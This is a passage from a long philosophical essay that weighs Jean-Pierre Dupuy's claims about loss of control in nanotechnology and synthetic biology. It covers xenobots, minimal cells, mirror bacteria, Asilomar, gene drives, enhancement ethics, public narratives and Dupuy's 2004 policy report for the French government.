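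Bensaude-Vincent and Guchet next looked at what laboratories were building. They classed Drexler's assemblers as Cartesian, since he imagined rigid parts that each do one job. He could drop the self-copying machines easily, which suggested to them that these had been just one more part. They also examined a "molecular wheelbarrow" from the group of Christian Joachim, a physicist in Toulouse. His team defined a molecular machine as a molecule "responding to the orders of its operator", a definition that requires control. But the wheelbarrow didn't move as the team had predicted, because the molecule was too floppy and quantum fluctuations kept it from settling. Joachim's team had been trying to make it roll, though Bensaude-Vincent and Guchet think these obstacles were probably the most interesting result of the work.

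They concluded that most nanomachines then under design were "old wine in new flasks". Their sample was small and they chose it themselves. Still, they were looking for the kind of machine Dupuy described and did not find a clear example, and Dupuy had commented on an earlier draft. They thought the danger lay in interactions between many small machines and the environment, which hardly anyone had studied. If they are right, people could lose control without anyone having tried to.

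The best support for Dupuy comes from an earlier paper by one of the two, Bensaude-Vincent's *Self-Assembly, Self-Organization* (2006), which sorts research on self-assembly into three strategies. In one, engineers borrow parts from living cells, such as strands of DNA, and keep strict control of the process. In another, they imitate the way nature builds. The chemist Jean-Marie Lehn, for example, mixes components that join, separate and rejoin until a stable combination emerges. Bensaude-Vincent compares his flask to a box containing the parts of every possible car. Chemists who work this way have to be ready for unexpected results.

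Bensaude-Vincent calls the remaining strategy integration, and says it "explicitly aims at losing control". Her example is Carlo Montemagno, a bioengineer at the University of California, Los Angeles, who wanted to build artificial membranes that fire like nerve cells and connect them into a system that recognises patterns. He wanted the system to have properties that none of its parts had, but he also wanted it to recognise patterns quickly and precisely, and she notes that he modelled it on a computer. Her quotations from him show that he wanted emergence, but she infers that he wanted to lose control.

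She also reports a count that helps answer Nordmann's question about how far researchers draw on theories of self-organization. Papers mentioning self-assembly rose from 86 in 1990 to 5,741 in 2005, when they made up about a tenth of all papers on nanotechnology. Only 176 of them, about 0.3 per cent of the field, dealt with self-organization, the idea on which Dupuy's argument depends. Counting words is crude, especially as Lehn uses the two terms more or less interchangeably, but even ten times as many papers would have been a small minority.

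### The case for soft machines

Richard Jones, a British physicist, thought engineers should copy biology much more closely, for reasons that had little to do with surprise. In *Soft Machines* (2004), he argued that at the scale of a protein, water molecules constantly batter objects, surfaces stick together, and water is so thick that nothing coasts. A tiny submarine would be impossible to steer. Drexler treated these conditions as obstacles, but cells use them. The battering brings molecules together, stickiness holds them in place, and floppy molecules that change shape make muscles contract.

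Jones also wanted to copy how cells control themselves. A swimming bacterium moves in a fairly straight line for a second or so, then tumbles and heads in a random direction. Molecules on its surface respond to food in the water, and while the concentration is rising, they trigger reactions that make the bacterium tumble less often. It therefore drifts towards food, although no part of it contains a map. In *Nanotechnology gets complex*, a post on his blog, Soft Machines, Jones argues that rigid central control tends to be brittle, even though it looks sensible, and that noisy surroundings require "complex, evolved control systems".

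Jones recommends such systems because they keep working when something unexpected happens. Dupuy might have cited him in support, since an engineer who follows this advice gives up directing each part, but Jones is proposing another way of staying in control.

Bensaude-Vincent compares this kind of engineer to a ship's pilot, who works with winds and currents he did not make. In *Two Cultures of Nanotechnology?* (2004), she had contrasted the pilot with a craftsman who imposes his own order on passive matter. When Jones praised the article on Soft Machines, a reader objected that every technology has to guide forces supplied by nature. That is true, but a pilot in a storm has fewer options than a clockmaker at a bench. The comparison suits Lehn and Jones well, and it counts against Dupuy, because a pilot who accepts the weather still wants to reach port.

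### What became of nanotechnology

The machines that Dupuy, Joy and Drexler argued about have not been built. Kurzweil predicted full molecular nanotechnology by about 2025. Twenty years after that forecast, Jones wrote in *The slow road to digital matter*, on Soft Machines, that Drexler's version remains largely unrealised. Some of its supporters blame a scientific establishment that denied it funding. Jones finds this unconvincing, because American disputes did not constrain researchers in China and proving a Nobel laureate wrong is a good way to make a career. He sees little progress on the six practical obstacles he listed in 2005. Researchers have made molecular motors and folded-DNA structures, but both work on principles closer to biology than to Drexler's gears.

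The National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026) requests 1.45 billion dollars, nearly three times what Clinton announced for 2001. Its examples include hardware for computing, heat-resistant materials for aircraft, water purification and coatings for windows. It defines nanotechnology as "the understanding and control of matter at the nanoscale". Like the verse in the American report of 2002, a definition written for Congress proves little about what researchers want, but the products are better evidence.

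Harper, in *Whatever Happened to Nanotechnology?*, argues that the field was absorbed into existing industries rather than failing. He sold market research on nanotechnology and co-founded NanoSight, a company that makes instruments for measuring nanoparticles, so he has an interest in this view, but his account of what customers asked for is still useful. They wanted to know about particle size, clumping and toxicity, and whether a factory could make the same material twice. An international committee has published 118 standards for the field. Personal Care Insights, a trade publication, reports that the European market for nanomaterials came to 140,000 tonnes in 2020. The largest group was metal oxides, which go into ordinary products such as sunscreen.

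Medicine is a fairer test for Dupuy, because it puts small artefacts inside living bodies. Fröhlich (2026), in *Hype vs. Health*, compares early visions of robots patrolling the bloodstream with what regulators have approved. By 2025 they had approved about 91 products, most of which carry a drug or coat an implant. Of 198 cancer drugs approved between 1998 and 2022, 15 were nanodrugs. The best-known products are the Covid-19 vaccines of Moderna and BioNTech, which wrap messenger RNA in tiny droplets of fat. Jones counts these droplets as soft machines because they assemble themselves and respond to their surroundings.

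The body did surprise the engineers. Proteins in the blood stick to a particle and hide the molecules that should steer it to a tumour. Developers relied on a coating to hide particles from the immune system, but it provoked an immune response in some patients. According to Fröhlich, drug release has been less predictable than with ordinary medicines, which has made approval harder. Nobody involved counts these surprises as successes, because a company can't sell a medicine unless it can make every batch alike.

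Dupuy could fairly point out that he and Grinbaum had conceded in 2004 that most products were plain materials. His claim was about where the whole enterprise was heading. But if he was right about nanotechnology, there should be more evidence of it after twenty years.

### Standard parts and a mysterious cell

By about 2008 Dupuy had turned his attention to synthetic biology. In the Metanexus essay he describes a meeting in Ilulissat, Greenland, in June 2007, where leading researchers predicted an organism with an artificial genome within a few years. He thought they were probably right. Their prediction came true in May 2010, when Craig Venter's institute announced a bacterium whose genome its researchers had built from bottled chemicals. The genome was a lightly edited copy of a natural one, and they had put it into an existing cell.

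The founders of synthetic biology seemed to want control over what they made. In 2005 the engineer Drew Endy, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set out how biology could become a branch of engineering. He wanted standard parts that anyone could order and combine, like screws with a standard thread. He also wanted to separate design from building, and to use abstraction so that someone assembling a genetic switch could ignore the DNA inside it, much as a programmer ignores transistors. That year he and two colleagues rebuilt more than a quarter of the genome of a virus that infects bacteria. They separated its overlapping genes so that they could change one without disturbing another. The new virus worked but grew less well, a drawback they accepted in return for a virus that was easier to understand.

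So Endy wanted predictability. Bensaude-Vincent classed the standard-parts programme as Cartesian and predicted that it would have trouble with the collective behaviour of living units. She cites a team at Berkeley that engineered bacteria to pass messages by linking up in pairs. The bacteria linked up so readily that they formed huge clumps that the researchers struggled to separate. Dupuy was right that living parts surprise the people who use them, but on this evidence he misread what synthetic biologists hoped for.

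The minimal cell comes closer to his description. In March 2016 Venter's group reported a bacterium with 473 genes, fewer than any other organism known to grow by itself in the laboratory. They had started from their 2010 cell, which had 901. Their first design, based on what biologists knew about each gene, did not produce a living cell. They then disrupted genes at random to find out which the cell could do without, and tested smaller versions of the genome an eighth at a time. Some genes had seemed unnecessary only because another gene did the same job, so the cell could survive losing either one but not both.

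The group had made the simplest cell in the world but could not say what 149 of its 473 genes did, which runs against Vico's view that we understand what we make. Here engineers did build a structure and then explore it. But they had stripped the cell down in order to understand all of it, and later researchers kept working on what was still unknown. Some of the minimal cells grew into odd shapes and sizes, for instance, and in 2021 a team found that putting back seven genes restored normal division.

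The cell also posed no threat of escaping, since it needs a rich broth and divides about every three hours, a third as fast as its parent. In 2023 biologists at Indiana University reported that they had let it evolve for 2,000 generations. Stripping the genome had roughly halved the cell's fitness, and evolution restored the loss. As Dupuy had predicted, the biologists wanted to see what an artificial organism would do if they left it to evolve, but they ran the experiment in flasks.

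### Frog cells and computer-written viruses

The Americans who made xenobots have come closest to Dupuy's engineer. Xenobots are clumps of cells from frog embryos, named after the African clawed frog, *Xenopus laevis*. Once separated from the embryo, about 3,000 cells stick together in a ball and grow tiny beating hairs that make it swim. In 2021 Sam Kriegman, Douglas Blackiston, Michael Levin and Josh Bongard reported that these balls could reproduce in a way nobody had seen in any organism. The researchers put a dozen balls in a dish with about 60,000 loose frog cells. As the balls swam, they pushed the loose cells into piles. Piles of more than about 50 cells could develop into new swimming balls, which could sometimes make piles of their own.

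The process died out after two generations at most. The team then used a computer simulation to evolve better shapes, including one like the letter C. Parents built in that shape gathered larger piles and kept the process going for up to four generations. Von Neumann had imagined a similar floating machine that makes copies of itself from a reservoir of spare parts, but the xenobots carry no instructions for building themselves.

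These researchers looked for surprising behaviour, found it and tried to get more of it. They even suggested that future technologies might become more useful as they spread, with little outside guidance. That is close to Kelly's view of technology, and it is strong support for Dupuy because it comes from laboratory researchers. The experiment itself fits non-mastery less well. Replication depended entirely on the experimenters, who had to supply fresh loose cells for every generation, and the balls live on the yolk inside their cells and fall apart within a couple of weeks.

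In September 2025 a group at Stanford University and the nearby Arc Institute reported the first complete virus genomes written by a language model, a program that had learned patterns in DNA roughly as a chatbot learns patterns in text. The group based its designs on a small, well-studied virus that has 11 genes and infects only bacteria. They built and tested nearly 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. Some grew faster than the natural virus, and a mixture of the new viruses overcame bacteria that had become resistant to it. One contained a protein from a distantly related virus, a substitution that human engineers had tried and failed to make.

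Endy's group had earlier separated this virus's overlapping genes to make it easier to work with. The 2025 group let the model write genomes that no one had worked out gene by gene, because they wanted viruses that people would not have thought of. They also tried to prevent other kinds of surprise. The model's developers had left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data, and the group used a harmless laboratory strain of bacteria as the host.

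This is a weaker kind of safety than Arnold has with her enzymes, because a virus copies itself and evolves, and the precautions work only if people choose to take them. Dupuy could say that engineers who build things without understanding them are moving from enzymes to things that reproduce, and that they have less control each time. That argument doesn't depend on what engineers want, and it is better than his argument about non-mastery.

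### The bacterium that nobody should make

On 12 December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science* about mirror bacteria, which do not exist. Many molecules of life come in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of hands, and living things use only one of them. Proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Immune systems and the viruses that keep bacteria in check both recognise bacteria largely by the shape of their molecules. The scientists feared that a mirror bacterium might evade many of these defences, infect people, animals and plants, and spread without natural enemies.

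They thought such a bacterium was at least ten years away. Even so, they asked that nobody create one unless compelling evidence emerged that it would be safe, and that funders not support work to create one. They did not trust containment, including safeguards built into the organism. They wanted research on individual mirror molecules to continue, because some might make good drugs.

The signatories were the people Dupuy's theory is about, including Endy, Venter and John Glass, a leader of the minimal-cell project. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, the first author listed, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave it up. If engineers regarded being out of control as the mark of success, a mirror cell would have been an ideal goal, but the researchers who might have made one decided against it because it would be out of their control.

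In 2025, discussion moved to where research should stop. Scientists met in Paris in June and in Manchester in September, and disagreed about intermediate steps toward a mirror cell, such as making mirror versions of the cell's protein-making machinery, which would also be useful for producing drugs. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a moratorium on mirror life. But no treaty followed, and in January 2026 the scientists behind the Doomsday Clock wrote that the international community still had no plan for the risk.

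Dupuy could reply in several ways. In his paper of March 2004 he called starting uncontrolled processes a temptation, and the researchers had plainly felt one, since some of them had taken public money to work on mirror life. Part of the attraction was also part of the danger, because the body breaks down mirror molecules slowly, which is good in a drug and alarming in a germ. It is also easy to give up something that no one can yet make or sell. This last reply is strong, and it means that the real test will come when someone can. The others show only that people may be drawn to a thing for its uses or out of curiosity and then find that they could not control it, like the careless sorcerer's apprentice, though these researchers stopped before they had made it.

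### Did the rules of Asilomar last?

Dupuy also replies that such promises do not last. The Ilulissat statement, with its warnings and rules of conduct, reminded him of the February 1975 conference at Asilomar in California. There, about 150 people, most of them biologists, agreed on how to resume the experiments they had suspended. He writes in the Metanexus essay that this attempt at self-regulation "had fallen to pieces" within a few years, and he blames the momentum of technology and the greed of the market.

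The participants had matched precautions to the estimated danger of each kind of experiment, from ordinary good practice up to sealed laboratories. For riskier work they also wanted weakened bacteria that would be unlikely to survive outside the laboratory, a deliberate effort to make living things easier to control. They deferred some experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned the agreement into detailed guidelines in 1976.

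Some of what followed supports Dupuy. In 1977 researchers in San Francisco, racing to copy the gene for insulin, used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. The conference had left biological weapons off its agenda, and the Soviet Union went on to use the new techniques in a secret weapons programme. The guidelines bound only institutions that took federal money, so companies could choose whether to follow them. From the late 1970s the NIH gradually relaxed them, while investors were putting large sums into the first biotechnology firms.

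But the main scientific reason for relaxing them was that experiments had found the risks to be lower than the participants feared. Dupuy himself advised people to follow a technology closely as it developed, which implies changing the rules when the evidence changes. The guidelines are also still in force after almost fifty years, so they have not fallen to pieces. In 2024 the NIH added requirements for gene drives, genetic changes designed to spread through wild populations. The guidelines have been a modest success in laboratories that wanted to comply, but Dupuy would be right to doubt that this is enough for mirror bacteria, where a single laboratory that refused could matter.

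### Where the claim fits

Gene drives are in some ways a better example for Dupuy than any he gave. An animal normally passes a given gene to about half its offspring. A gene drive copies itself from one chromosome to the other, so nearly all the offspring inherit it, and it can spread even if it harms its carriers. In 2018 researchers at Imperial College London reported releasing mosquitoes with a gene drive into cages of ordinary ones. Females that inherited two copies were sterile, and the populations died out within 7 to 11 generations. The researchers hope to suppress the mosquitoes that carry malaria, which kills around 600,000 people a year.

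The engineers of a gene drive want a process that carries on without them. If they had to keep releasing mosquitoes, or could easily recall the drive, it would lose much of its value in a region with few roads and little money. By releasing it, they would deliberately give up much of their control. But they want one exact result, not a surprise, and anything else the drive did in the wild would be a failure.

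Dupuy thought that the desire for surprise would lead to a loss of control. Arnold's results surprise her, but she keeps control of them. The designers of a gene drive would give up control even though they want no surprises. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who helped to propose gene drives of this kind in 2014, has since worked on versions that stop spreading after a limited number of generations. He also signed the warning about mirror bacteria.

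## If nothing sacred forbids remaking human beings, what is Dupuy's objection?

Dupuy also has an ethical objection to NBIC, which would hold even if engineers kept control of everything they made. He thinks people who learn to remake themselves are losing the means to decide what they ought to become. He does not believe that anything sacred forbids remaking human beings, and he thinks the programme's promoters, who tended to hear this kind of objection as religious, misunderstand it.

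### Playing God

In June 2007 the ETC Group responded to news from Craig Venter's institute by saying, "For the first time, God has competition." The group had misread the news, because the researchers had only moved a natural genome from one species of bacterium into another. In the Metanexus essay, Dupuy complains that such remarks encourage the promoters to believe that their critics object to "playing God".

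Dupuy thinks that anyone who believes the Bible forbids remaking human beings has confused it with Greek myth. In Greek myth the gods punish people for rising too high, whereas the Bible presents human beings as God's partners in creation. Following Max Weber and others, he adds that Christianity itself helped to rid the world of sacred prohibitions. Science went further by treating nature as a system of causes from which no rule of conduct follows. He concludes that appeals to a natural or divine limit no longer have a foundation. Many believers would disagree, and the Catholic Church, for instance, still condemns making embryos in a laboratory because doing so separates procreation from the union of a married couple.

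His best evidence is the golem, the artificial man of Jewish legend. In *Les défis éthiques des nanotechnologies* (2006), Dupuy retells a thirteenth-century story that he learned from Atlan. The prophet Jeremiah makes a golem as the culmination of a long ascent towards holiness and knowledge, because he can be sure he understands how God made man only if he can do it too. But this golem can speak, and it asks Jeremiah whether he realises what confusion he has caused, since nobody who meets a stranger in the street will now know whether God or Jeremiah made that person. Jeremiah, who had not thought of this, takes the golem's advice and unmakes it. He concludes that people should seek the knowledge to create a man but refrain from using it.

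The story presents human creation as admirable, but it ends with Jeremiah setting himself a limit. It is less useful as practical advice, because Jeremiah had to make the golem to find out that he could, and he was lucky to be able to unmake it. The scientists who gave up on mirror bacteria stopped before making any, because they doubted that anyone could undo it.

Dupuy's remark about the dream of becoming God, which Goffi quotes against him, describes an ambition and does not imply that God forbids it.

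### Limits that people set themselves

Dupuy holds that every free society rests on some principle of self-limitation. He takes this from Rousseau and Kant, who defined freedom as obedience to a law that one gives oneself. Rousseau wanted citizens to feel that the laws of the state, which they knew they had written, were as far beyond their control as the laws of nature. Dupuy thinks this becomes impossible once people dream of making nature to order, because nothing then lies outside their will.

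Embryo research is a good test of this. In 1984 a British committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock had to decide how long scientists should be allowed to keep human embryos alive in the laboratory. An embryo develops continuously, so there was no obvious place to stop. The committee chose 14 days, about when the first trace of the body's axis appears. Parliament made this limit law in 1990, and many other countries adopted it. It lasted for decades even though everyone knew that people had chosen it, but for most of that time nobody could keep an embryo alive that long. Laboratories came close in 2016, and in 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research dropped its blanket ban on going further. People can evidently set limits without basing them on anything sacred, although Dupuy could say that this one weakened as soon as it became inconvenient.

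Dupuy worries most about losing the distinction between the living and the non-living. The distinction has no meaning at the scale of a nanometre, since a DNA molecule is not alive. Some admirers of synthetic biology, including the science writer Philip Ball, welcomed the prospect of showing that no threshold separates life from other matter. Scientists who claim to be God's equals disturb Dupuy less than those who make this distinction meaningless. He compares the second group with suicide bombers, who blur the difference between killer and victim, and predicts that their science will be capable of violence "no less horrifying".

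The prediction does not follow. If someone removes a heap of sand one grain at a time, no single grain marks the end of the heap, but a heap is still different from a bare floor. Biologists disagree about whether viruses are alive, yet they still treat dogs differently from stones. Most people's ethics do not depend on life alone, or they would feel guilty about killing bacteria when they wash their hands. They care more about whether a creature can suffer, and a chemical account of the cell does not change that.

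### Why ethics would fail when people need it

Dupuy considers the following problem more serious than any question about a particular technology. Put in steps, his argument in the Metanexus essay is:

1. New technologies give people ever more power to reshape living things, including their own bodies and minds.
2. The more people can do, the more often they have to decide what they ought not to do, so they need more ethics.
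3. They gain this power by thinking of the mind as a machine.
4. A machine is an object that can serve any purpose, and it has no authority to choose one.
5. The belief that gives people their power therefore also removes the agent who could decide how to use it.

Dupuy asks in whose name people will exercise power over themselves if they regard their own will as a blind mechanism. He says this is the reason for his "profound pessimism".

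Step 3 is only partly true, because a surgeon who puts an electrode in a patient's brain can still believe in the soul. Step 4 is the crux, and many philosophers reject it. These compatibilists hold that people can be free and responsible even if physical causes determine everything they do. Suppose one driver hits a cyclist during his first epileptic seizure and another does so while reading a text message. Physical processes in the brain explain both accidents, but only the second driver is to blame. He would have put the phone down if he had seen a police car, whereas no reason could have stopped the seizure. On this view, responsibility depends on whether a person can respond to reasons, and a mechanism of the right kind can do that.

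Dupuy might reply that he is describing what people will come to believe, whether or not it is true. If they think of themselves as machines, they may stop holding themselves responsible. Psychologists have tested something close to this. In 2008 Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler reported that students cheated more on an arithmetic test after reading a passage by Francis Crick that called free will an illusion. Several attempts to repeat the result failed, and a 2023 review of 145 experiments, co-written by Schooler, found little evidence that weakening people's belief in free will changes how they behave. These findings count against Dupuy but don't refute him, because reading one passage is a mild treatment compared with growing up in a culture that takes the machine view for granted.

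A better version of his argument does not need the machine view. A man might be offered a pill that would remove his wish to spend time with his children, so that he could work long hours contentedly. Judging by the values he has now, he would refuse it, but judging by the values he would have afterwards, he would be glad he took it. The more of his desires he can change, the less he has left to judge by. He can still use his present values, as people do when they decide whether to have children. But his difficulty is real, and it comes from the power to change his desires rather than from a theory of the mind.

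### Born instead of made

Arendt wrote in 1958 that the future man scientists promised to produce seemed possessed by "a rebellion against human existence as it has been given". She called this existence "a free gift from nowhere (secularly speaking)", which he wanted to exchange for something he had made himself. Dupuy thinks NBIC is this rebellion. Its champions promise to defeat death, and Dupuy also detects a subtler complaint, that people are born for no reason and without choosing to be.

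Dupuy takes his account of the complaint from Günther Anders, a German philosopher who was Arendt's first husband. At an exhibition of machines in California in 1942, Anders noticed that a friend lowered his eyes and hid his hands behind his back, as if embarrassed to bring such clumsy instruments near the machines. Anders called the feeling Promethean shame, the shame of having "been born instead of made". *Engaging Narratives and the Limits of Lay Ethics* (Nordmann and Macnaghten, 2010) describes a newer form, in which people who expect technology to conquer death worry that they were born too early to benefit.

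Dupuy adds an argument from Jean-Paul Sartre. Free people are always reaching for something they are not yet, and only things are fixed in what they are. A man who had made himself completely would be a finished product and no longer free. In this way, great pride in human powers leads to the belief that human beings are obsolete.

But nobody could make himself completely. If parents chose their daughter's genes, she would still have a body she had not chosen, as everyone always has. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas worried instead that she might not feel she was the author of her own life. This worry, about one person's power over another, seems more serious than the shame of having been born.

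Defenders of enhancement, the use of technology to improve healthy people, ask why anyone should be grateful for what is given. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 2005 that some of nature's gifts, such as cancer, malaria and dementia, are poisoned, and that people are wise to refuse them. In his view, dignity depends on what someone is and can become, not on where they came from. Under a test he proposed with Toby Ord, anyone who thinks it would be bad to raise a human ability such as memory, and also bad to lower it, should explain why the present level is the best. *Adapting Ourselves, Instead of the Environment* argues that humans have always used technology, even clothes and cutlery, to extend their abilities, though it does not treat wearing jeans as morally equivalent to altering genes.

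These are good replies to someone who thinks that whatever is natural is right, but Dupuy has said that nature gives no rules. So he has to explain what is wrong with rebelling against it. His answer has to be that the rebels come to despise what they are. That may happen in some cases. Some deaf people, for example, have objected to cochlear implants because they feel that the surgeons treat them as defective. But probably not everyone who gets a hip replacement comes to despise what they are.

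Kahane and Savulescu (2013) also argue, in *Normal Human Variation*, that many objections to enhancement are really reasons to enhance people in a different direction. If Dupuy is right that people lack the moral resources to handle their power, he has given a reason to look for ways to strengthen self-control or sympathy. He would presumably reply that this again treats the mind as an object, but that would not show that such enhancement could not work.

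Dupuy ends the Metanexus essay with a story from von Foerster. In Vienna after the war, a husband and wife returned from two different concentration camps and found each other alive. She died about six months later, and he fell into a despair that nobody could relieve. The psychiatrist Viktor Frankl asked him whether he would want Frankl to create a woman exactly like his wife, with all her memories and jokes, if God gave Frankl the power. The man thought for a while, said no and began a new life. Dupuy concludes that people do not love a list of characteristics, and he fears that those who want to remake the world know only such lists.

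The story is moving, but it does not count against the machine view. The man wanted his wife, and a perfect copy would have been somebody else. A materialist can agree, because two things can be exactly alike and still be distinct. Someone who loses a wedding ring may be unhappy with an identical replacement without believing that the original had a soul.

### Four confusions in nanoethics

By 2007, ethical writing on nanotechnology had become a field called nanoethics. In his paper that year on the field's philosophical foundations, Dupuy accused it of several confusions, most of which he had already described in the 2006 French article.

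Dupuy says that the field confuses ethics with prudence, by which he means the rational management of risk, and reduces moral questions to a comparison of costs and benefits. In the French article, he likens this to a physicist confusing mass with weight, and estimates that 90 per cent of the reports, articles and books he had consulted made the mistake. He takes an example from *Splicing Life*, a 1982 report on genetic engineering by an American presidential commission. *Splicing Life* says that if people kept altering themselves genetically, they might stop thinking of a person as someone with a fairly stable character, and it treats this as one more uncertainty. Dupuy replies that there is nothing definite to be uncertain about, because the choices people make now will partly determine the values by which they later judge those choices.

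Suppose a safe drug against shyness went on sale. If most people took it, their grandchildren might regard shyness as an illness and the drug as an obvious benefit, but if few did, their grandchildren might find taking it sad. An official adding up costs and benefits today would have to choose between these verdicts, and could not do so by calculation. This is Dupuy's strongest point against cost-benefit analysis. It has little force for toxic nanoparticles, because people will still consider lung disease a harm in fifty years. Dupuy also argues from consequences himself when he warns that science will lead to violence.

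Dupuy next distinguishes technique from technology. A technique is a device or method, while technology in his sense is the technique together with the discourse that surrounds it. He borrows an example from Arendt. When the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, the press welcomed it as a step towards escape from imprisonment on Earth. Arendt remarked that philosophers had called the body a prison for the soul, but nobody had ever thought of the Earth as a prison for the body. People had dreamed of leaving before they could do it. Dupuy thinks such dreams have effects of their own, so he wants ethicists to study them. Britain's Royal Society instead dismissed most of the American report on NBIC in 2004 as closer to science fiction than to serious science.

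The last confusion is between human nature and the human condition. Arendt used "the human condition" for the basic circumstances in which people live, such as birth, death, the Earth and the presence of other people. Human nature is what people essentially are, if they have an essence at all. Dupuy complains that ethicists ask how technology will affect human nature, a question nobody can answer, and so avoid asking how it will affect the human condition. If a drug let people live for 300 years, philosophers could argue indefinitely about whether those who took it were still human. They would do better to ask what would happen to marriage or inheritance, and whether there would be room for many children. People on either side of the enhancement debate could usefully follow this advice.

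### Argument Number Ten

Dupuy joked that debates about nanotechnology had become so predictable that people could number the arguments and answer Argument Number Ten with its matching counterargument. Béland, Patenaude and colleagues (2011) started from this joke in *The Social and Ethical Acceptability of NBICs for Purposes of Human Enhancement*. They examined 14 articles from the journal *NanoEthics*, along with books and reports, to find out why "transhumanists" such as Bostrom and Kurzweil made no progress against "humanists" such as Habermas and Francis Fukuyama.

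They give four reasons. First, the two sides use the same words in different senses, so "dignity" can mean a person's right to choose or a limit on what anyone may choose. Second, neither side shows why the other should accept the basis for its arguments. Third, both start from general principles and have trouble applying them to cases, such as when they try to distinguish treatment from enhancement. Finally, neither side can expect a secular democratic state to turn its moral views into law, and a vote settles a dispute without showing who was right.

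*From 'Hard' Neuro-Tools to 'Soft' Neuro-Toys* likewise describes two camps repeating the same arguments about drugs and devices for the healthy brain. But Béland and colleagues' conclusion depends partly on how they classified the writers. They describe Bostrom as "unconditionally for" the technologies, although in 2002 he listed the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology among the ways humanity might die out.

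They count Dupuy among the humanists and treat his view as an appeal to the good life, in which people accept that they are finite. This fits his use of Arendt and Anders, but it leaves out his argument that the machine view undermines the people who have to make the choices. It also gives him odd opponents, such as the American writer Ramez Naam, whom they quote as saying that "playing God" is the highest expression of human nature. Dupuy comes close to agreeing with Naam in his golem story, up to the point where Jeremiah unmakes the golem.

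### Five stories about nanotechnology

If Dupuy is right that people are running out of ethical resources, this should be apparent when they discuss a new technology. Researchers on DEEPEN, a European project that ran from 2006 to 2009, listened to groups of ordinary people in Britain and Portugal talk about nanotechnology. Dupuy contributed to the project but was not on the research team. Davies, Macnaghten and colleagues (2009), in *Reconfiguring Responsibility*, list him under "additional input" and say that the project commissioned a paper from him, and Nordmann and Macnaghten call him a discussant and commentator.

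According to *A Lay Ethics Quest for Technological Futures*, each group first discussed hopeful and gloomy accounts of what nanotechnology might bring. A few days later it met again, turned its main concerns into a sketch and performed it for the others. The researchers found five familiar stories in what people said, and Dupuy gave each of them a name of his own:

| Story | What it warns of | Dupuy's name |
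|---|---|---|
| Be careful what you wish for | Getting exactly what one wants may lead to disaster | Desire |
| Opening Pandora's box | Meddling may release evils that nobody can put back | Evil |
| Messing with nature | Redesigning nature upsets old boundaries, such as that between living and non-living | The Sacred |
| Kept in the dark | Ordinary people have no power over what is coming | Alienation |
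| The rich get richer and the poor get poorer | Business and the powerful will take the benefits | Exploitation |

Dupuy argued that the first three tell a single ancient story, while the other two are modern because they blame only human beings. In *The Narratology of Lay Ethics* (2010), the published version of his paper, he objects that the ancient stories don't account for what has radically changed in the modern world. This follows from his view of religion, since someone who complains about messing with nature relies on a sacred order that he thinks has gone.

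Ferrari and Nordmann developed the point in the philosophical half of the project's report. They wrote that nanotechnologists generally do not play God, but look at nature as if it were just another engineer, and not a very good one, since it had to rely on evolution. If so, people who fear that scientists are defying a sacred order have misjudged what the scientists are doing.

Thorstensen (2014), in *Public involvement and narrative fallacies of nanotechnologies*, criticised the project's findings, and in particular criticised Dupuy's paper for implying that ordinary people are out of touch. Kearnes, Macnaghten and Davies (2014), in *Narrative, Nanotechnology and the Accomplishment of Public Responses*, replied that Dupuy had found a gap between the public's stories and the scientists' assumptions, not a fault in the public. The reply is only half convincing, because someone whose story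 does not fit the facts has missed something. But Nordmann and Macnaghten suspected that most academics had missed it too.

The five stories are weaker evidence about the public than they look. The researchers chose groups to show a range of views, not to represent the population. The accounts they handed out already mentioned control over nature, uncertainty and risk, so the groups may have been repeating some of what they read. All the groups in Britain and Portugal expected nanotechnology to end in some kind of disaster, but groups in Brazil did not, which suggests the pessimism is not universal.

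Even so, the groups pose a problem for Dupuy, who says that people's ethical resources are shrinking as their power grows. These people used very old ideas to question a technology most of them had barely heard of. He can answer that the ideas no longer have a foundation. But a society that wants to limit itself needs enough people who share a conviction and are willing to act on it, and they can do that without agreeing on its foundation.

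## What did Dupuy ask governments to do?

In November 2004 Dupuy and Roure advised the French government to support nanotechnology and to assess it ethically as it developed. Their report is Dupuy's fullest attempt to turn his criticism of NBIC into policy. It relies on ongoing normative assessment, a method he had worked out with Grinbaum, but which nobody had yet made into a procedure officials could follow.

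### A report for two state councils

A joint section on innovation and business, run by Dupuy's mining council and Roure's council for information technology, asked the two of them to prepare for an evaluation of French nanotechnology policy. Parliament's technology office and the national academies had already covered much of the science, so Dupuy and Roure took a broader view. The first part of their report is about risks and ethics. They then discuss how nanotechnology might merge with the other NBIC fields, which they call "meta-convergence", and end with what France should do at home, in Brussels and in international talks.

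Nanotechnology was hard even to measure. No official classification of industries or products included it, and patent offices filed it under chemistry, physics or the closest other field. Market forecasts were little help. The National Science Foundation expected a world market of a trillion dollars by 2015 but had not published its method, and the shares that Dupuy and Roure quote for computing, materials and the life sciences add up to 106 per cent.

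### Was nanotechnology inevitable?

The joint section had accepted that nanotechnology was inevitable before Dupuy and Roure began. They explain this by saying that only nanotechnology will overcome the immense problems of industrial societies, such as climate change, ageing and pollution. That is a reason to want the technology, but not a reason to expect it. In the next sentence, they admit that physical, economic and social uncertainties could decide whether it is viable.

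Competition is a better reason. By their figures, public spending in 2003 came to 1,070 million euros in the United States, 810 million in Japan, 250 million in Germany and 180 million in France. They thought a country that fell behind in this "economic war" might become dependent on others. So France could hardly have stopped nanotechnology alone, but governments had chosen to spend this money. Bensaude-Vincent writes in her preface to Laurent's book that political will brought nanotechnology into existence. Thoreau (2012), in *Nanotechnologies et « innovation responsable »*, also attributes its development mainly to political will.

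Dupuy had said something similar himself in a paper for *Techné* with Grinbaum. They call it "a gross simplification" to treat technology as developing only by its own logic, and they expect moratoria and bans to have a major impact on research. This is hard to reconcile with calling a moratorium naive. Perhaps he meant that governments could steer nanotechnology but not stop it. That is a reasonable view, but then ministers needed to know which parts they could still refuse, and Dupuy and Roure do not tell them.

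### What counts as a risk

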